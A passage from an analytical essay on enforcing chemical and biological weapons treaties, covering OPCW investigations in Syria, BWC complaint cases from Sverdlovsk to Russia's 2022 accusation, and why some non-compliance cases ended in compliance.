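No member has requested a challenge inspection in the nearly thirty years since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. A government that requests one has to disclose what it suspects, and perhaps how it knows. It would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and the accused state could respond with a request of its own. The accused state can also take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to give them access to the site, which may be long enough to clean up a laboratory.

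Syria was a special case because the OPCW's decision of September 2013 already let inspectors visit any site that another member named, unless the Director-General thought the request unwarranted. That decision does not explain why the US has accused Russia and Iran of breaching the Convention without ever demanding an inspection of either. The right to demand an inspection was meant to deter cheating, but it can do so only if governments expect someone to use it. The longer it goes unused, the more hostile a first request would look.

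### Who was responsible?

Chemical attacks continued after Syria joined the Convention, many of them with chlorine, and three bodies investigated them. States do not have to declare chlorine because industry uses so much of it, but the Convention forbids using it as a weapon.

| Body | Who created it | What it could decide | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission | The OPCW's Director-General, April 2014 | Whether there had been a chemical attack | It kept working after 2017 |
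| Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW | The Security Council, August 2015, by 15 votes to 0 | Who was responsible | Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017 |
| Investigation and Identification Team | The OPCW's members, June 2018, by 82 votes to 24 | Who was responsible for attacks in Syria that the joint body had not settled | It began work in 2019 |

Russia voted for the joint investigation in 2015. In 2016 the investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the armed group Islamic State for one mustard agent attack. Western governments proposed sanctions on Syria, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed them.

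On 4 April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for this attack too, partly on chemical evidence. Manufacturing leaves impurities in sarin that can show how its ingredients were made. The impurities in samples from the town matched DF from the stockpile that Syria had surrendered. Syria had supplied some of the samples itself, so it could not easily attribute the match to rebel tampering. The match also suggested that Syria had not given up all its DF.

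Russia objected that the investigators had not gone to Khan Shaykhun or taken samples at the air base from which they believed the aircraft had flown. The investigators replied that the town was too dangerous and that they already had enough evidence from it. They visited the air base, but only to talk to people there. Russia's objection about the base was reasonable, since searching it for sarin would have been an obvious step. But Russia first vetoed the investigation's renewal on 24 October, two days before the investigators delivered their report, so their methods at Khan Shaykhun cannot have been the whole reason. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate on 16 and 17 November, including one for only thirty days, and the investigation ended.

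The UK then took the matter to the OPCW. At a special conference in June 2018, members voted to have the organisation itself identify the attackers in Syria. Such decisions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count.

Russia and its supporters argued that the Convention gives the OPCW technical tasks and does not mention assigning blame, which only the Security Council may do. They said that letting the OPCW assign blame required a formal amendment. The British side answered that the Convention requires the conference of members to review compliance and take "the necessary measures" to correct breaches, which it can hardly do without knowing who committed them.

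The British reading is stronger, because nothing in the Convention reserves attribution for the Council, and the members were not claiming the Council's power to impose sanctions. But the decision had political drawbacks. The 82 states that voted for it were fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members, and Syria refused to let the new team into the country.

### Douma, 7 April 2018

The attack on Douma, a town near Damascus, shows how the new team reached its conclusions and what its critics disputed. On the evening of 7 April 2018, rebels still held the town but were close to surrender. According to the team's report of January 2023, at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine onto apartment buildings. One burst on a roof terrace and filled the building below with gas, killing 43 people the team identified by name. The other went through a roof, came to rest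 on a bed and leaked slowly.

Investigators need a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence since its collection, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. OPCW inspectors seal samples on site and send them to at least two approved laboratories, mixed with control samples. At Douma this record started late because the Fact-Finding Mission did not reach the buildings until 21 April. By then Syrian and Russian forces controlled the town, residents had buried the dead, and an unknown number of people could have touched the cylinders.

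The later team therefore checked each piece of evidence against others from independent sources. It considered 70 samples and statements from 66 witnesses, along with videos, satellite images and computer models of how the gas had spread. Chlorine disperses quickly, and its simpler residues are also found in salt and bleach. Laboratories instead looked for compounds that form when chlorine reacts with substances in wood, and found them in wood from the buildings.

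Syria and Russia said rebels had staged the scene. In April 2018 Russia brought 17 Syrians to The Hague, where the OPCW is based, to say there had been no chemical attack. Several had appeared in a video of people being hosed down at a hospital, and they said smoke and dust had made people choke. Their account may be true of the people they saw, but it does not explain the bodies in the apartment building.

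A more serious challenge came from inside the OPCW. An assessment by Ian Henderson, an engineer who had worked on the case, leaked in May 2019. He thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. On this view, earlier shelling had made the holes in the roofs. A second former inspector complained that managers had ignored doubts about whether chlorine could have killed the victims so quickly.

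The dispute over the cylinders matters most because the rebels had no aircraft, so if the cylinders fell from the air, the Syrian government or its Russian ally must have dropped them. Three outside experts studied the damage for the Fact-Finding Mission and found that falling cylinders could have caused it. The Mission thought an explosion was unlikely, because there were none of the fragment marks that a shell would have left. The later team concluded that people died so quickly because the burst cylinder had released very high concentrations of gas straight into the building.

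The OPCW handled its dissenters poorly. In 2020 its Director-General, Fernando Arias, said the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, and pointed out that they had seen only part of it. He may have been right, but he answered doubts about the evidence by criticising the people who raised them. The OPCW did better in its 2023 report, which examined the staging theory at length. The team asked Syria and other governments for evidence to support the theory and received nothing concrete.

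Syria had also refused to let the OPCW take away the best physical evidence, the two cylinders that inspectors had sealed. In July 2021 it announced that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them about 60 kilometres from where inspectors had last seen them.

The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is common in international fact-finding. It is lower than the balance of probabilities, which John Carlson proposed for findings of diversion, and far lower than the standard of a criminal court. A critic could fairly say that this standard is too low for accusing a government of killing 43 people. The team answered that it was not a court and could not punish anyone. Prosecutors who use its evidence have to meet their own standard. The evidence on the cylinders seems stronger than the team's standard required, since the alternative is that rebels staged two impacts,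 gathered dozens of bodies and released enough chlorine to leave traces in the wood, all during a bombardment.

### Suspension and the return of Syria's rights

The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare the weapons it had used and resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did neither, and on 21 April 2021 the conference of members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, sit on the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation.

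No member had lost these rights before. The penalty did Assad very little harm, and he never met the conditions for ending it. But it left all of Syria's duties in place, and it was a formal judgement by a large majority that no permanent member of the Security Council could block. The Convention also allows the OPCW to bring grave cases to the Council, but Russia would have been ready to veto action there.

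The OPCW's dealings with Syria changed after Assad fell, much as the IAEA's did. On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) gives the reason as a "significant change in circumstances".

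Syria had not finished disarming by then. The OPCW confirmed that Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In late September, according to the state news agency, Syria was still working with inspectors to destroy weapons that Assad's government had never declared (Hammoud, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026). In November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

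Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing the steps demanded in 2020, so the Executive Council was rewarding a new government for its cooperation before those steps were complete. This was sensible, because the people now opening the stores had not hidden them.

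## Biological weapons: complaints to the Council with no inspectors

The OPCW could assign blame in Syria because it already had inspectors, laboratories and a governing body that could vote. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which came into force in 1975, has none of these, only a support unit of four people in Geneva. A member can report a breach to the Security Council, but it has to find the evidence itself.

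### Consultation, then complaint

Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans the means of delivering them as weapons.

Under Article V, members promise to consult one another about any problem. Later conferences added a formal consultative meeting, which any member can request. The meeting reaches conclusions by consensus, so the accuser and the accused both have to agree. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, recalls that the lawyer Jozef Goldblat pointed out in 1972 that friendly countries do not need a consultation procedure and hostile ones will not cooperate in it.

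Article VI lets a member that "finds" another in breach complain to the Council, with "all possible evidence". Members must cooperate with any investigation that the Council "may initiate". Zanders observes that the accuser must be certain, while the Council is free to do nothing. The drafters prepared but dropped a Council resolution to accompany the treaty, which would have committed the Council to act on complaints and ruled out a veto.

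Members are also supposed to declare their relevant laboratories and activities every year, and 99 of the 184 did so in 2022. No organization checks the declarations, and most governments can keep theirs confidential.

### Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, while American intelligence analysts suspected an accident at an army microbiology centre in the city. The US asked for an explanation in March 1980, and the Soviet government repeated that the cause was infected meat.

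The Soviet account was hard to disprove from abroad because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and people catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government, found the account plausible for years.

The evidence that settled the question had remained in the city. Two local pathologists had kept tissue from the autopsies, although the KGB had seized the hospital records. The damage, concentrated in the chest, showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the army centre, the direction the wind had blown that day, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in May 1992 that military work had caused the deaths.

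Even this did not prove a breach of the BWC. Meselson's team calculated that less than a gram of spores might have caused the outbreak, and a laboratory testing vaccines could lawfully hold that much. The proof came from people who had worked in the Soviet programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed weapons. The Soviet government had set it up in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the treaty. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy head, reached the US in 1992 and described plants built to produce anthrax by the tonne. That year Russia formally declared that an offensive programme had existed, though American and British officials thought the declaration left out a great deal.

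No government took the case to the Council or even requested a consultative meeting. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation, and in 1980 the evidence was circumstantial. It was much stronger after Pasechnik defected, but by then the American and British governments wanted to protect the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and their arms control talks with him, so they raised the matter with him privately. That was defensible, and it got specialists into some of the institutes, which a vetoed complaint would not have done.

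### What the visits of the 1990s established

American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. They saw equipment for testing how explosions spread aerosols, and their hosts gave evasive answers about it. In September 1992 the US, the UK and Russia agreed to open non-military sites to one another's experts, who could take samples and interview staff. American and British experts visited four more sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994.

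The visits supported the defectors' accounts. At some sites the teams found production capacity that medical or veterinary work did not easily explain. They could not establish that the programme had ended, because Russia never opened the army's laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk. Over the next few years the three governments failed to agree on rules for military sites, and the visits lapsed.

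Russian experts made return visits, including one to a site in Indiana where the US had built a biological weapons plant during the Second World War. The drug company Pfizer owned the site by then, and the Russians argued that it was still suited to making weapons. American drug companies took this as a warning of what international inspections might mean for them.

### Why a laboratory proves so little

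Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the total with a state's records. Biological weapons have no equivalent of the significant quantity, because a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days. The fermenters used for vaccines can also produce anthrax, and a state can destroy the product and disinfect the vessels before any inspectors arrive.

Another difficulty is that the same work can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ production plant in Nevada from commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The CIA had also built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. The US called both projects defensive, and they may well have been, but it is very unlikely to have accepted the same explanation from Iran.

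Inspectors can still find a hidden programme if they have enough information and power. UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. This discovery helped force Iraq to admit the programme in July 1995. But the Council had given those inspectors exceptional powers after Iraq lost a war.

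### The inspection protocol

In 1994 the BWC's members set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The draft would have created an organisation much like the OPCW. States would have declared their most relevant facilities, and inspectors would have visited some of these and investigated suspected breaches. The members could have suspended a violator's rights.

In 2001, governments still disagreed about export controls and how much inspectors should see. The group's chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text. On 25 July the US rejected it and said no redrafting would make it acceptable. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped.

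American officials argued that the protocol would be unlikely to catch a cheat, who could work in an undeclared laboratory or clean up a declared one. They also argued that honest countries would risk revealing their companies' trade secrets and their defences against biological attack. Supporters replied that no inspection system catches everyone, but that a cheat would at least have to make false declarations, which inspectors or a defector might later expose.

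The US was probably right that routine visits would rarely find a weapons programme, but its argument is much less convincing for investigations of a specific event. At Sverdlovsk in 1979, a team that arrived within weeks and could interview doctors and examine the autopsies might have disproved the meat story. The Soviet Union might well have refused to admit such a team, but the refusal would itself have been a breach that other governments could prove, as it was in North Korea.

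### Cuba's accusation, 1997

During those negotiations, Cuba became the first country to request a consultative meeting. In December 1996 it had discovered an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. Cuba linked the infestation to an American crop-spraying aircraft, used against drug crops, that had crossed the island on 21 October while flying from Florida to Grand Cayman. Cuba said the aircraft had released a cloud. The US replied that the pilot had only used smoke to make the plane visible to a nearby Cuban airliner.

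Members met in Geneva for three days in August 1997, with the UK in the chair. Cuba and the US presented their cases on the first day, and other members asked for more time. Twelve states then sent written observations. In December the British chair reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed.

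Cuba's evidence was a coincidence of timing, and it was weak because the insect had been spreading through the Caribbean since the 1980s. But no independent expert had examined the aircraft, the fields or the insects. Cuba asked for an investigation and the US opposed it. Zanders suggests that the US could have sought independent DNA analysis to trace the insects' origin, and that Cuba could have asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate. Neither country did so, and the matter went no further.

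### Russia's complaint, 2022

Russia made far larger accusations after invading Ukraine in February 2022. It said the US was paying for military biological research in Ukrainian laboratories. The US had openly supported the laboratories through a programme it started in 1991 to secure Soviet weapons and give Soviet weapons scientists other work. Ukraine had signed an agreement in 2005 to take part in the programme's biological branch.

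| Russia's evidence | The answer to it |
|---|---|
| Secret documents captured in the laboratories described the projects and their funding | Many had been on public websites for years, including that of the US embassy in Kyiv |
| Ukraine destroyed its pathogens after the invasion to hide illegal work | The World Health Organization had advised this, so that fighting would not release them |
| The US military paid for the work | The US had described such projects in its reports to BWC meetings as peaceful assistance, which the treaty encourages |
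| The UN could not verify Ukraine's declarations | True, but this is not evidence of a weapon |

Zanders treats the accusations as disinformation. He has advised the EU's delegation at BWC meetings, so he is not neutral. But none of Russia's evidence identified a weapon or an agent that lacked a peaceful use.

Russia used each step of the procedure in turn. On 13 June 2022 it sent questions to the US and asked for answers within ten days. The US replied that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable" and requested better copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June it called a consultative meeting, in which 89 members took part. On the first day of the main session, delegates discovered that Russia was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome. Eight countries eventually sponsored the statement, including China, Cuba and Syria. Syria had signed the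 treaty but not ratified it.

On 24 October Russia lodged the first complaint ever made under Article VI. It also proposed a resolution to create a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's fifteen members, which would have included Russia and the US but not Ukraine. The commission would have had to report by 30 November, just after the BWC's next review conference opened.

The Council voted on 2 November. China and Russia voted in favour, France, the UK and the US voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. Some of the ten had asked for a precise mandate and rules because the commission would set a precedent, but Russia reportedly ignored these requests. Several said afterwards that a government that had failed to persuade a consultative meeting should not bring the same evidence to the Council.

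The Council's president said the draft had failed to get "the required number of votes" and did not mention a veto. Zanders infers that the vote was procedural and so could not be vetoed. This inference is doubtful, because presidents use the same words whenever a substantive draft gets fewer than nine votes. Legal experts for at least one permanent member considered the matter substantive. If they are right, a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself even when nine other members want one.

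China argued that Russia's questions deserved a fair investigation. A credible investigation would have been useful, even to Ukraine, but the proposed commission could not have carried one out. Russian forces had held the laboratories for months, so nobody could have guaranteed that evidence found there was genuine. The UN's disarmament office told the Council that it knew of no weapons programme in Ukraine, but that it had no mandate or resources to investigate. Russia's ambassador mocked the office for this. In August 2023 Russia was still telling BWC members that its questions were unanswered.

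### The Secretary-General's mechanism

The UN has one way to investigate without the Council's permission. Any UN member can report a suspected chemical or biological attack to the Secretary-General, who can then send a team. The General Assembly approved this mechanism in 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, and the Council endorsed it in 1988. A UN team working under it confirmed in 2013 that sarin had been used near Damascus.

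The mechanism covers only the use of weapons. It might have helped with Cuba's accusation, but not with Russia's, because Russia did not allege an attack. It would not have covered Sverdlovsk either, where the deaths resulted from an accident. It has no permanent inspectors and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. Investigators need safe access and the consent of the state concerned. Zanders notes that in March 1988 UN investigators could not reach the Iraqi town of Halabja after Iraq's chemical attack there, because Iranian forces held it. No Secretary-General has yet used the mechanism to investigate a suspected biological attack.

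### The negotiations in 2026

The US reopened the subject in 2021 by proposing a working group on measures that might "enhance assurance of compliance", according to CBW Events (2022). Members agreed to form one at the end of 2022, and its remit made verification a formal topic under the BWC for the first time in twenty years (UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC*).

On verification, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) mainly proposes a second working group rather than an inspectorate. The new group would consider on-site inspections, mandatory declarations, ways to investigate alleged breaches and perhaps a permanent organisation. Like the current group, it would work by consensus, and it would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The draft would also raise the support unit's staff from four to seven.

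By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no part is binding until they agree on the whole. They had settled most of the verification topics the second group would discuss. They were still arguing about how far the work of this group and other new bodies should depend on consensus, and about controls on exports of biological materials and equipment. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals, while exporters want to keep the decision for themselves.

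CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, although almost all the other delegations broadly supported the draft. The US also questioned language about legally binding verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

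The final session opened on 7 December with five days to finish the report. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates that artificial intelligence and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop, and that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group's chair has suggested finding ways for the 2027 review conference to put some decisions into effect immediately. But under the draft's timetable, inspectors are unlikely before the mid-2030s, even if every government agrees.

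## Why some cases ended in compliance and others did not

Inspectors could make it possible to prove a breach of the biological weapons treaty, but under the nuclear and chemical treaties proof has often achieved nothing. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, anticipated this problem in *After Detection – What?* (1961), written while governments were debating how well they could detect secret nuclear tests. He argued that a government is deterred from cheating by the fear of losing more from other countries' response than it gains from the violation, not by the risk of discovery itself.

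Suppose inspectors catch nine violations in ten, but governments punish only one in five of those caught. A violation then has an 18 per cent chance of being punished (0.9 × 0.2). Perfect inspection would raise that only to 20 per cent, while punishing two in five of the violations caught would raise it to 36 per cent.

### Ten cases side by side

Ten cases have enough of a record to compare. The times are approximate, and the votes are for, against and abstaining.

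| Case | Who found the breach | Time to finding, then to Council action | Board's vote on the finding | Permanent members | Penalty | Way out offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, from 1991 | Foreign intelligence, then inspectors | Under 4 months; Council had already acted | 31–1–3 | United, then split over relief | Trade embargo, later invasion | End of export ban, which the US stopped supporting | Disarmed, but few believed it |
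| Romania, 1992 | Its own new government | 2 months; no action | No vote | No dispute | None | None needed | Compliance |
| North Korea, from 1992 | Inspectors | Under a year; 13 years to sanctions | 28–2–4 | China resisted pressure | UN sanctions from 2006 | Oil, reactors, better relations | Eight-year plutonium freeze, then weapons |
| Libya, 2003–08 | Foreign intelligence, then Libya itself | 3 months; 6 weeks to a friendly statement | No vote | United | None for this breach | End of American sanctions | Compliance |
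| South Korea, 2004 | Inspectors, then South Korea itself | No finding | No vote | No dispute | None | None needed | Compliance |
| Egypt, 2004–05 | Inspectors | No finding | No vote | No dispute | None | None needed | Cooperation, with some questions left open |
| Iran, 2002–15 | Opposition group, then inspectors | 3 years; 15 months to sanctions | 22–1–12 | United on limited sanctions | UN sanctions, heavier American and EU ones | Sanctions relief and some enrichment | Kept the 2015 limits until 2019 |
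| Iran, 2018–26 | Israeli intelligence, then inspectors | 6 years; 3 months to snapback | 19–3–11 | Split | Restored UN sanctions; bombing by Israel and the US | Delay of snapback, talks with the US | Unresolved |
| Syria's reactor, from 2007 | Foreign intelligence, then inspectors | 3 years; no action | 17–6–11 | Split | None from the UN; Israel had bombed the site | None | Compliance after the government fell |
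| Syria's chemical weapons, from 2013 | UN and OPCW investigators | 5 weeks from the Ghouta attack to a Council resolution | Not an IAEA case | United in 2013, then split | Loss of OPCW voting rights | No American bombing | Gave up its declared stock, hid some |

Among these cases, only Libya's government gave up a nuclear weapons programme and saw the Board close its case while it was still in power. The governments responsible in Romania, Iraq and Syria had fallen by the time the Board closed their cases. The Board has never cleared a government still in power after finding it in non-compliance by a contested vote. This is partly because governors have little to dispute when a government has already admitted its violations.

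### Evidence and speed

Good evidence has not been enough to secure compliance. The evidence against North Korea was strong, but the country still built a nuclear arsenal. Evidence has had more effect on what governments admit than on what they do, and it led Iran to make admissions in 2003.

The source of the evidence also matters. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, noted that North Korea's was the only major case the IAEA had detected by itself. Most of the others began with information from intelligence agencies or political opponents, so the accused state could blame its enemies until inspectors had their own samples.

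Quick findings of noncompliance have not reliably led to compliance. The Board took less than a year to reach a finding on North Korea and three years on Iran, and both cases led to a negotiated freeze that later collapsed. The quick findings against Romania and Libya came after those countries had confessed, so cooperation probably explains the speed. Delay does the most harm when it lets evidence disappear, as it did at the North Korean and Syrian reactors. In both places, getting inspectors in sooner would have helped more than an earlier Board vote.

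### What great-power agreement achieves

Agreement among the permanent members predicts fairly well whether the Council will act. All five supported the Board's votes to report Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2006, and all five voted for the Council's resolution on Syria's chemical weapons. China opposed the finding against North Korea in 1993, and China and Russia opposed the findings against Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2025. None of these three findings led the Council to adopt new sanctions within a year.

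A government commits itself to less by voting on the IAEA Board than by voting in the Security Council. In February 2003, China and 30 other governors voted to report North Korea to the Council again, and nobody voted against, but China then resisted action in the Council.

The Iran deal's snapback mechanism protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the panel of experts that would monitor them. Snapback restored both in 2025, with the panel's mandate due to expire on 26 September 2026. Nine days before that date, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate, although eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. A veto had also ended the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea in 2024.

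Even a united Council may not get compliance, as the sanctions on North Korea up to 2017 showed.

### Has the Board become more political?

Findlay compared the Board's votes of 1991, 1993, 2005 and 2011 and found that support for findings of non-compliance had fallen each time. He called this "stark evidence" for the view that the Board was becoming more politicised. Later votes, and a 2006 vote missing from his chart, make the trend less clear.

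| Vote | What the Board decided | For–against–abstaining | Share of all 35 members in favour | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Finding and report | 31–1–3 | 89% | Both for (Russia as the Soviet Union) |
| North Korea, April 1993 | Finding and report | 28–2–4 | 80% | China against, Russia for |
| Iran, September 2005 | Finding only | 22–1–12 | 63% | Both abstained |
| Iran, February 2006 | Report | 27–3–5 | 77% | Both for |
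| Syria, June 2011 | Finding and report | 17–6–11 | 49% | Both against |
| Iran, June 2025 | Finding only | 19–3–11 | 54% | Both against |
| Iran, June 2026 | Demand for access | 21–3–10 | 60% | Both against |
| Iran, September 2026 | Report | 23–3–8 | 66% | Both against |

Support was lowest in 2011 and has risen since. The most recent vote drew slightly more support than the 2005 finding against the same country. The series also leaves out Romania and Libya, where the Board acted without a vote, and the lopsided North Korean vote of 2003. With those cases included, support does not decline steadily up to 2005.

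The votes show that China and Russia have moved from support or abstention to consistent opposition, but not why governments voted as they did. The strength of the evidence and the likely consequences of a finding differed from case to case. A governor might have abstained in 2005 out of loyalty to Iran, or because of the recent invasion of Iraq. The board's membership also changes, since half the elected seats come up for election every year. In June 2026 one member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). It is therefore hard to draw conclusions from a difference of two or three votes.

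A Board decision can be political even when it is reached by consensus. No governor forced a vote on South Korea in 2004, when the US was protecting an ally. Iran, however, treats a lack of consensus as proof of bias. After the September 2026 vote, its mission in Vienna complained that the Board had once again adopted a political resolution "nonconsensually", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. A better test of politicisation would be whether a government judges similar breaches differently when a friend commits them, which vote totals don't show.

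### Sanctions, and the violations that never happened

The effect of sanctions depends on how exposed a country's decision-makers are, which can differ greatly from how exposed the country is. Iran accepted limits after losing more than half of its oil exports, which fits the expectation that countries that trade heavily are more vulnerable to sanctions. Iraq fits it much less well, because its leaders escaped most of the hardship.

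*Targeted Sanctions* (Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, 2016), by an international research group called the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, is the broadest study of the UN's targeted sanctions. It divides UN sanctions since 1991 into more than sixty episodes, each with a fairly stable set of aims and measures. Researchers judged an episode effective only if the target largely did what the Council wanted and the UN sanctions contributed to that. By this standard, sanctions forced a change of behaviour in about 10 per cent of episodes. They were effective at limiting what the target could do, and at signalling disapproval, in a little over a quarter. Most of the episodes concerned armed conflicts, so the figures are only a rough guide to weapons programmes. Governments also nearly always used other pressure alongside UN sanctions, which makes the sanctions' contribution hard to isolate.

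The threat of sanctions may be effective even if sanctions, once imposed, have a low success rate. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that their main effect comes before a weapons programme begins. In 1976 and 1977 the US passed laws cutting off aid to countries that traded in sensitive nuclear technology outside safeguards. Miller combined statistics on which countries started weapons programmes with a dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that after the late 1970s, countries that depended heavily on the US tended not to start programmes. The governments that did start them were mostly isolated and had less to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them.

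Suppose twenty governments are tempted to build a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters sixteen. The other four go ahead because they care least about sanctions, and only one of them later gives in. A historian who studied only those four programmes would report a success rate of 25 per cent, although sanctions or the threat of them had stopped seventeen of the twenty governments.

The ten cases above are a poor sample for judging the whole system because they include only governments that broke the rules and got caught. They leave out governments that were deterred. A government that considers a secret enrichment plant and drops the idea has no reason to announce it, and inspectors have nothing to find. The cases also leave out governments that cheated without getting caught, which could make the system look better than it is.

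Miller's evidence cannot fully separate the effect of fearing sanctions from the effects of friendship with the US. Countries that depend on American trade often have American military protection as well, so they have less need for a bomb. His finding also concerns American sanctions, which the president and Congress can impose without the agreement of Russia or China. It is weaker evidence that a threat that depends on the Security Council would work.

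### Relief, guarantees and force

North Korea in 1994, Libya in 2003, Syria in 2013 and Iran in 2015 all accepted serious limits in return for something specific. Cooperation declined when sanctions relief stopped looking credible, as happened with Iraq in the 1990s and Iran after 2018.

Credible relief has the best record of the conditions compared here, but its effect may be smaller than that record suggests. Governments usually make firm offers only to a country that already seems ready to deal, so the country may have been close to agreeing anyway. Relief also does not guarantee honesty. North Korea and Syria both kept hiding things after they made their deals.

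Security guarantees have hardly been tested. The 1994 agreement with North Korea promised formal assurances that the US would not use nuclear weapons against it, which fell far short of an alliance. Libya had no promise that protected Gaddafi in 2011. South Korea, which did have an alliance with the US, dropped a weapons programme in the 1970s when Washington put that alliance in question. That case is encouraging, but the US could threaten to withdraw its protection only because it was already providing it. A promise of protection is much harder to make credible to a country that the US has spent years threatening to bomb.

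Threats of force have produced quick concessions when the target had a clear way to avoid an attack, as Iraq did in 2002 and Syria in 2013. Actual attacks have had more mixed results. Israel's bombing in 2007 permanently ended Syria's reactor project, but neither that attack nor the 2025 strikes on Iran established where the uranium was, and it still had to be accounted for afterwards.

### When inspections reveal too much

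Inspections can make an attack easier. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman build a theory around this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). In their mathematical model, two rivals would both save money by limiting their weapons, but each has to be sure the other is not cheating. Monitoring provides that assurance, but it also shows the monitoring side what its rival has and where, which might help it win a war.

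An agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating in time, but not so much that the inspected state becomes dangerously exposed. If detecting cheating in time requires more transparency than that state can safely allow, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, and they will keep arming even though a limit would leave both better off.

Iraq after 1991 is one of the cases Coe and Vaynman use to test the theory. UNSCOM investigated the security services that hid Iraq's weapons and also kept Saddam alive. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the services' communications. Iraq's complaints about spying were therefore partly true, although Iraq had also used those complaints to protect real secrets.

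The theory suggests that an inspected state may refuse access even when it has nothing left to hide, because answering honestly could still help an enemy choose targets. This does not justify every refusal. North Korea, for example, refused access after Blix had offered to discuss protecting its military secrets. Inspectors can sometimes reduce the danger by limiting what they check, for example by using sealed instruments or accepting limited access to a building. These limits work best when inspectors are looking for something specific.

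### Help or punishment?

Some scholars think the emphasis on punishment is mistaken. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. When they fail, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or expertise to carry it out, or change takes time. Sanctions are hard to organise and often look illegitimate. The Chayeses recommended openness, technical help, ways of settling disputes, and steady pressure on a government to explain itself.

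The IAEA's everyday work supports this, since most of the problems its inspectors find are minor. Goldschmidt adds that simply naming uncooperative states in the agency's confidential annual safeguards report has often improved their behaviour.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They called an agreement deep if it makes governments behave very differently than they would without it. A deeper agreement usually makes cheating more tempting. In Iklé's terms, it raises the gain from a violation, so the penalty must be heavier to raise the expected loss too.

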